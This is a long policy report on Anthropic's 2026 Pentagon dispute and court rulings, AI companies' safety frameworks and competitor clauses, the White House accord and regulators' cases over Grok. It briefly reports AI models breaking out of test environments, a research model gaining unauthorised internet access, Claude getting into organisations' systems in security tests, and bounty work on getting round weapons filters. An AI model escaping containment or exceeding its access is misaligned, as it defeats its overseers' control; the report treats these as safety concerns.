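OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a contract worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the central term, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Anthropic had refused essentially the same wording. OpenAI nevertheless claimed that its deal had its own red lines and "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's" (OpenAI, 2026).

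OpenAI later published more of its contract with the Pentagon. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store*, under the contract OpenAI's systems would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon would not use them for unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. These limits cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's but are narrower. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons applied even where no law or policy required human control, and its surveillance ban was not limited to "unconstrained" monitoring.

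OpenAI's claim is more convincing on enforcement. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and can update. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon crosses the red lines. Anthropic had no such visibility into how the military used Claude. Amodei nevertheless called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press.

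Less is publicly known about the other two companies, xAI and Google. The Pentagon said in December that it would add xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, The Information reported. By the end of February, Anthropic was the last major firm withholding its technology from the new military network, according to Roya News' *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal*. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Together with his January order, this suggests that xAI and Google accepted use for any lawful purpose, although their contracts could contain qualifications like OpenAI's.

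Rivals took Anthropic's place almost immediately, and the Pentagon got the wording it wanted. OpenAI still said that it had kept comparable limits, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Both actions suggest that OpenAI thought some people cared about the restrictions.

### The penalties in court

Anthropic stood to lose more from the Pentagon's other penalties than from losing the contract. The company told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because military contractors would have to stop dealing with it. It sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

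In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the penalties on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The law Hegseth used in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Lin noted that Anthropic could not access or alter Claude once the military had deployed it. She also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying of their contract talks, "I think we are very close here."

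Lin said the Pentagon was free to pick another supplier and did not order it to keep using Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it remained focused on "working productively with the government".

The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing the active military conflict. On 25 September, it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing legitimate national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude and barring its use in defence work.

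Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

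Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the penalties would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. Trade associations for government contractors feared that their members could be penalized next. These briefs are evidence of opposition to the penalties, but someone could sign one without agreeing that AI companies should limit military uses.

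### App rankings, downloads and uninstalls

Consumers reacted within a day. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February (Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026)). *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower for the days around the refusal. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

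US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on the Saturday compared with the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Lee does not say how many people deleted the app. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% that day but ended the weekend only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall may have been a normal weekend dip. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's.

Farrant (2026) reported for Euronews that the boycott campaign QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants by early March. The campaign later claimed 2.5 million, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Those totals include people who only shared a post or signed up on the campaign's website. Even if all 2.5 million had cancelled, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Some participants also had other grievances, including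 a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Claude led the App Store only briefly, and by mid-March ChatGPT was first again, with Claude second (9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store*). On Android, ChatGPT had never lost the lead, according to EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*.

Advertising explains part of Claude's rise. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th on 28 January. During the Super Bowl on 8 February, Anthropic ran commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and Claude's daily users rose 11% afterwards (EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%*). Claude ranked 42nd on the day of the game and entered the top ten within a week. By the middle of the week of the refusal, it was sixth. Most of the climb came before the dispute, which therefore probably accounts for only the last few places.

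OpenAI's deal is a much better explanation than the advertisement for why so many people deleted ChatGPT on one particular Saturday, because the advertisement had come out three weeks before.

### Paying subscribers and businesses

Subscriptions are better evidence than downloads because they cost money. Indagari, which analyses card payments by about 28 million US consumers, found that the number of paying Claude customers rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Sign-ups spiked in March after the refusal, and the number of paying customers kept growing.

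An earlier report on Indagari's data doesn't fully match this. EMARKETER reported in *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* that subscriptions had already more than doubled in early 2026, with the steepest rise from late January through February. The two reports may use different measures. If the steepest rise did begin in January, it started a month before the refusal. EMARKETER also credits new products and viral marketing.

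Businesses had more to fear from the dispute. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told it they were worried about the blacklisting, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But businesses did not leave Claude in large numbers. Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks the share of its business customers that pay for each AI developer's products.

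| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Under 8% | About 32% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | About 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

The figures come from VentureBeat, Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic's share had tripled before the refusal, and its gain in February was already a record. Its gain in March was even larger, so the dispute may have helped. But OpenAI's share hardly moved in March, so most of Anthropic's new customers must have been businesses buying AI for the first time or adding a second supplier. OpenAI's share fell in April, more than a month after its Pentagon deal.

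Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks image plays a part. In *How did Anthropic do it?*, he suggests that choosing between the two companies is becoming "a signal of identity as much as a choice of technology". He compares it with the blue and green message bubbles that separate iPhone users from everyone else. Ramp's data can't show whether Anthropic created that image by refusing the Pentagon or whether people preferred Claude for coding.

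The refusal at least did not ruin Anthropic commercially. But Lin's order suspended the broadest penalties within a month, so the sales figures don't show what would have happened if every military contractor had been forced to drop Anthropic.

### Claude's part in military operations

Anthropic's new admirers may have overestimated its distance from the military. In his statement of refusal, Amodei boasted that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. He listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses, and called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy".

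The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after the blacklisting. The Pentagon was still using Claude while phasing it out. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

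Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it, and that he said a human makes the final decision. It is plausible that he didn't know, since Anthropic can't see how the military uses its models. But that also means the company could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two limits.

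Claude could have had a role at Minab even under full compliance with Anthropic's terms. Anthropic had refused to supply weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, but its terms allowed a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve, however quickly the officer has to decide. Anthropic also changed some of its other commitments when it revised its safety framework in the same week that it refused the Pentagon.

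## Safety frameworks that let a company match its rivals

Anthropic's revised framework took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. The revision removed the company's best-known promise, which was to stop training or releasing more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic cited competition as the reason in the policy itself, whereas outsiders have to infer a competitive motive at Meta and OpenAI from leaks, lawsuits and timing.

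Other developers have also written competitor clauses, which make a safeguard or a pause depend on what rival companies do. These clauses cover severe risks rather than sexual images, but they are the clearest written evidence that one company's weak safeguards could lead another to weaken its own.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted largely of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. The company called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

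Under these rules, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could build a model sooner than the safeguards that model needed. The wording was still firm in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by citing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

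Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. It also hoped that such policies would become industry standards or be written into law.

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its release, and eleven other companies had one by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union now require some developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. But a company can copy the format of a safety framework without copying how strict it is, and xAI's framework, which often uses the word "may",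 is an example.

The pledge also had exceptions from the beginning. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exceptions considerably. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

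Anthropic already had a competitor clause while its public reputation still rested on the pause. Williams and Freund point out that the clause made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle, although many people thought the pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

### What replaced the pause

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic promises to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons that are at least as strong as ASL-3. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who can get exemptions, and payments to people who find ways around the safeguards.

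The more demanding measures are now recommendations for the industry. One is security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but cannot commit to following them on its own.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a TIME interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the reason. He said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and he denied that the company had made a U-turn.

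Anthropic had other reasons besides competition. It had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly, and it doubted that any company could reach the highest level of security without government help.

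Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. That is a good argument for changing the rules, but it would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors.

The policy does not name a rival whose conduct forced the change. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". The change also seems to have been planned long in advance. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that staff could read early discussion of something like the new approach by January 2025. That was before the company published the firm wording of May 2025, and a year before the Grok scandal. Anthropic was therefore responding to the prospect of a race, and there is no sign that xAI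 or any other company prompted the revision.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay its models because of where its competitors stand. Both concern "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic would delay if it had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead.

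Anthropic would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, could make a strong safety argument. In that case, it promises to match or exceed their protection before going ahead.

Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and four rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and three of the rivals have excellent safeguards but the fourth has almost none. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. If the fourth rival improved its safeguards, the promise to delay would apply.

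Uncertainty about competitors has the same effect, because both promises apply only when there is good evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information and will have to use its judgment. A rival that discloses little could therefore have as much effect as one with weak safeguards.

In the appendix, Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's new safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top. The cost condition limits the promise, however, because companies are most tempted to skip expensive safeguards.

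### Reports in place of a tripwire

In place of the pause, Anthropic offered more disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments".

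The reports have special rules for arguments about competitors. A company makes a marginal-risk argument when it says that its own model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. If Anthropic relies partly on such an argument while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish:

- what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards
- how that comparison affected its assessment
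- what benefits it sees in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve a report. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. This makes it harder for executives to use competitors as an excuse in private. But Anthropic still chooses the evidence, and an outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves.

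In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic supports its case on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) with claims about its own models, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This is an argument about absolute risk, so whether it holds does not depend on what rivals do.

The Roadmap has also produced at least one result. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that could match the combined ability of all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme to find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. A non-binding goal can evidently lead a company to act, although Anthropic both set the target and judged the result.

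### Revisions after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company called this mostly a clarification. The change partly answers critics who thought Anthropic had ruled out pausing on its own, but the company could keep its promise to consider a pause without ever pausing.

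Later that month the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. This improves oversight because the executives whose judgment is under review no longer have the final say over who examines it.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, narrows the threshold for AI that automates AI research. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would stay constant and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI was doing a great deal of the work. The company argues that the threshold should capture the start of a dramatic acceleration, and that a steady trend may well continue. But the definition of a "highly capable" model depends on this threshold, so narrowing it means the two promises to delay may apply later.

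Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic share completely unredacted Risk Reports with as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Other staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy ahead of its stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

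### The clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included a competitor clause that was more precise than Anthropic's. If another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower the safeguards it required for that kind of capability. It first had to rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

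Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was much vaguer. The company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| Framework | What the clause depends on | What the company may do | Approval and disclosure |
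| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Hold back from adopting its own | Nothing specific to this provision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower safeguards for that capability, but stay above the rival | OpenAI's leadership decides, and the company announces the change |
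| Anthropic, February 2026 | A rival is close behind and lacks a strong safety case | Go ahead without meeting the industry-wide recommendations | Board and trust approve if the comparison is important, and a Risk Report explains it |

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had no clause letting the company match its rivals, but competitors could still affect its decisions. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that gave attackers the same help, Meta's model would no longer meet that test, and Meta might rate it as less risky. This marginal-risk comparison was part of how the framework defined danger, so Meta could apply it without announcing an exception.

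OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's current policy differ mainly in where they start. OpenAI started from its full safeguards and needed proof that a rival was careless before lowering them. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic now starts from a lower level of safeguards and adds the stronger ones if others do so or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows how safe a competitor is, OpenAI's wording keeps the stronger safeguard in place, while Anthropic's does not require it.

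The clauses also differ in how easily outsiders could detect their use. OpenAI promised to announce any reduction, and Anthropic would have to explain a marginal-risk argument in its Risk Report. Google DeepMind could decline to adopt a safeguard because others had not, and outsiders might never learn the reason. In February, Anthropic changed course by rewriting its policy rather than using its 2024 clause, so a count of how often companies use their clauses would miss the largest change so far.

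### The argument for not pausing alone

The case for competitor clauses starts from the fact that the danger from AI depends on every developer. Suppose five companies offer models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and none has good safeguards. If one company withdraws its model, an attacker can use one of the other four, so the company loses its customers and the danger barely changes. If all five act, the attacker can't get that help from any of them.

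Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer study the most advanced models or influence policy.

This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker needs only one unprotected model, so a second adds little risk. But a rival's uncontrollable model doesn't make Anthropic's model easier to control. Each additional model that might act against its developers adds a separate chance of disaster, so a rival's dangerous model doesn't justify a company's own.

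The argument also assumes that a careful company does more good than harm by staying at the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks the benefits are larger. He says many recruits have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become more interested in the practice. Good practices could plausibly spread this way, since AI companies compete fiercely for staff, but his only evidence is his own account.

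Honesty is another argument for the new policy. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old one. They compare three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the pledge but using its escape clause, or dropping the pledge and explaining why. They prefer the last. They first reacted negatively to the revision, and became more positive mainly because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

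Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably.

### The argument against

Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, thinks that impression was deliberate. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to Habryka, this reassured people who might otherwise have objected to working at Anthropic. Thomas, the Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He defended the new policy as an improvement but said that the company and many of its staff had shown "pretty poor judgement" by making the old commitments sound much more ironclad than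 they were.

Neither critic wanted Anthropic to keep a policy it would not follow. Habryka called the old one unworkable, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change before it had to break the pledge. They object that if a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it is about to become difficult, governments and competitors have less reason to rely on any promise it makes, including those in the new appendix.

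Anthropic says it will be safer if others are demonstrably safe, so it needs ways for companies to trust one another. Abandoning its pledge made that trust harder to build, which weakens the policy on its own terms.

Another objection is that each clause makes the others easier to use. Google DeepMind's commitment might depend on what Anthropic does, and Anthropic's now depends partly on what Google DeepMind does. If each waits for the other to adopt an expensive safeguard, neither will, even if both would prefer that both did. OpenAI's clause requires its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, which limits the damage by preventing two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

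Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering new transparency in return. Many of those companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so its retreat matters more than one by xAI would. Mowshowitz predicts the same and expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead.

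The AI Safety Index recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges. This gives some support to this fear, but the order of events makes it hard to blame any one company. Anthropic broadened its clause on matching rivals in 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote theirs in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026. The companies may have copied one another, or each may have concluded separately that its promises would be too expensive to keep.

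The new approach also removes a clear tripwire. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told TIME that it could have a "frog-boiling" effect, with danger rising gradually and no single moment that sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund argue that governments would probably notice if a leading company stopped work because it thought its model was too dangerous, but that a report in which the company called the risk unacceptable and said it would continue anyway would attract much less attention.

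They also found changes that had little to do with competitors. Anthropic removed an earlier threshold that would have required it to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyber operations, without saying why. Months later, Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Competition may explain why Anthropic gave up the pause, but it doesn't explain well why the company shortened its list of risks.

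If the problem is collective, the solution should be too, and Williams and Freund argued in March that by its own logic Anthropic ought to be pushing much harder for regulation. The company later did more of this. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring every frontier developer to publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. Such a law would require competitors to do much of what Anthropic already does voluntarily, which would make competition more even and also suit Anthropic commercially.

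### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of the most advanced models should have:

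- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Musk signed the accord for xAI, whose own framework had promised considerably less. If the company follows it, an outsider will examine its safeguards against severe risks for the first time under a commitment that its main American rivals share. Mascellino lists those risks as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems, so the accord does little for the women whose photographs Grok altered.

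The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually be appropriate. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility.

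A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps a later law. Still, independent audits could make competitor clauses less harmful. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, and it currently has few ways to get that evidence. Credible audits of all six companies might provide it, or might show which company the others are using as an excuse for weaker safeguards.

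### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei's November essay went well beyond the accord. He wrote that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real" and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development of frontier AI. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

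The proposal binds nobody unless Congress acts. Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules that protect it from competition. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following the principles and has begun working with embedded evaluators. It has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

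On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Participants could no longer use a careless competitor as an excuse, because they would all stop at the same point. But the agreement needs a measure that companies can't manipulate. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable, though he published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate. For now, this proposal doesn't bind anyone either, including OpenAI.

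OpenAI's safety cases, by contrast, already apply to its own work. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These rules don't depend on any agreement with competitors, though OpenAI can still change them, as Anthropic did with its own.

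Both companies have also recently paused some work without waiting for others. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

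The two pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the argument that no company can stop unless others do too. But neither shows that a company would accept a long delay while its rivals moved ahead. OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, and Anthropic's covers only general release, so the company can continue to train models and use them internally. In April Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would go ahead almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company.

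## What regulators did, and to which companies

The White House accord and the AI companies' own proposals are voluntary, but in January 2026 several governments began using binding laws in response to Grok. Their investigations concerned xAI and the social network X, while some of the new rules covered the whole industry. US states and the Federal Trade Commission have also pursued OpenAI and Anthropic over matters unrelated to Grok.

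### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom (2026) listed the duties it would examine, including whether X had prevented people in Britain from seeing child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and whether it had removed such content quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

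Platforms must update their risk assessment before they significantly change their service, and this less obvious duty may suit the case best. Letting users edit anyone's photograph with a single click looks like a significant change. Ofcom could find X at fault for launching the feature carelessly, without ruling on individual pictures.

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the public "will not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*. Almost eleven months later, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. It had sent X legally binding requests for information, and it announced a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation.

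On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to concentrate on illegal content. It set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content without making findings on them. Ofcom had earlier found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check, and X had fixed the fault. That repair is the clearest result of the investigation so far, but according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case.

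The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described the October announcement as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had broken the law. Ofcom is more cautious on its own page, where it says it is still gathering evidence and aims to publish another update before the end of the year. X also has the right to respond to any provisional findings, so a final decision in 2026 looks very unlikely.

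Some of the delay comes from the Act itself. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or cut off its payments, but Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom can start this process only while the site is still breaking its duties. Even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. A company can therefore avoid a block by fixing a problem once people notice it, though it might still be fined. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim action itself. That power could have helped in the first days of January, when Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour.

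Ofcom had acted against other platforms before it turned to Grok. By 12 January it had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including one against an AI nudification site that lacked robust age checks.

### Privacy regulators

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could go further than Ofcom because it could investigate xAI as well as X. It opened formal investigations into both on 3 February. Pictures of identifiable people are personal data, so the ICO could examine whether the companies had processed them lawfully and had built safeguards into Grok's design (ICO, 2026). It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. In *X marks the spot*, the law firm Macfarlanes calls the ICO's route "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" because the legal questions are familiar.

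Ireland's privacy regulator then opened an inquiry into X on 17 February over sexualised images of Europeans, including children (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

In October the ICO reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI had changed how they handle personal data in Britain or promised to. The ICO said it would keep working with developers that "engage constructively" and intervene against those that exposed people to avoidable harm (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). In the same statement, it confirmed the investigations into X and xAI.

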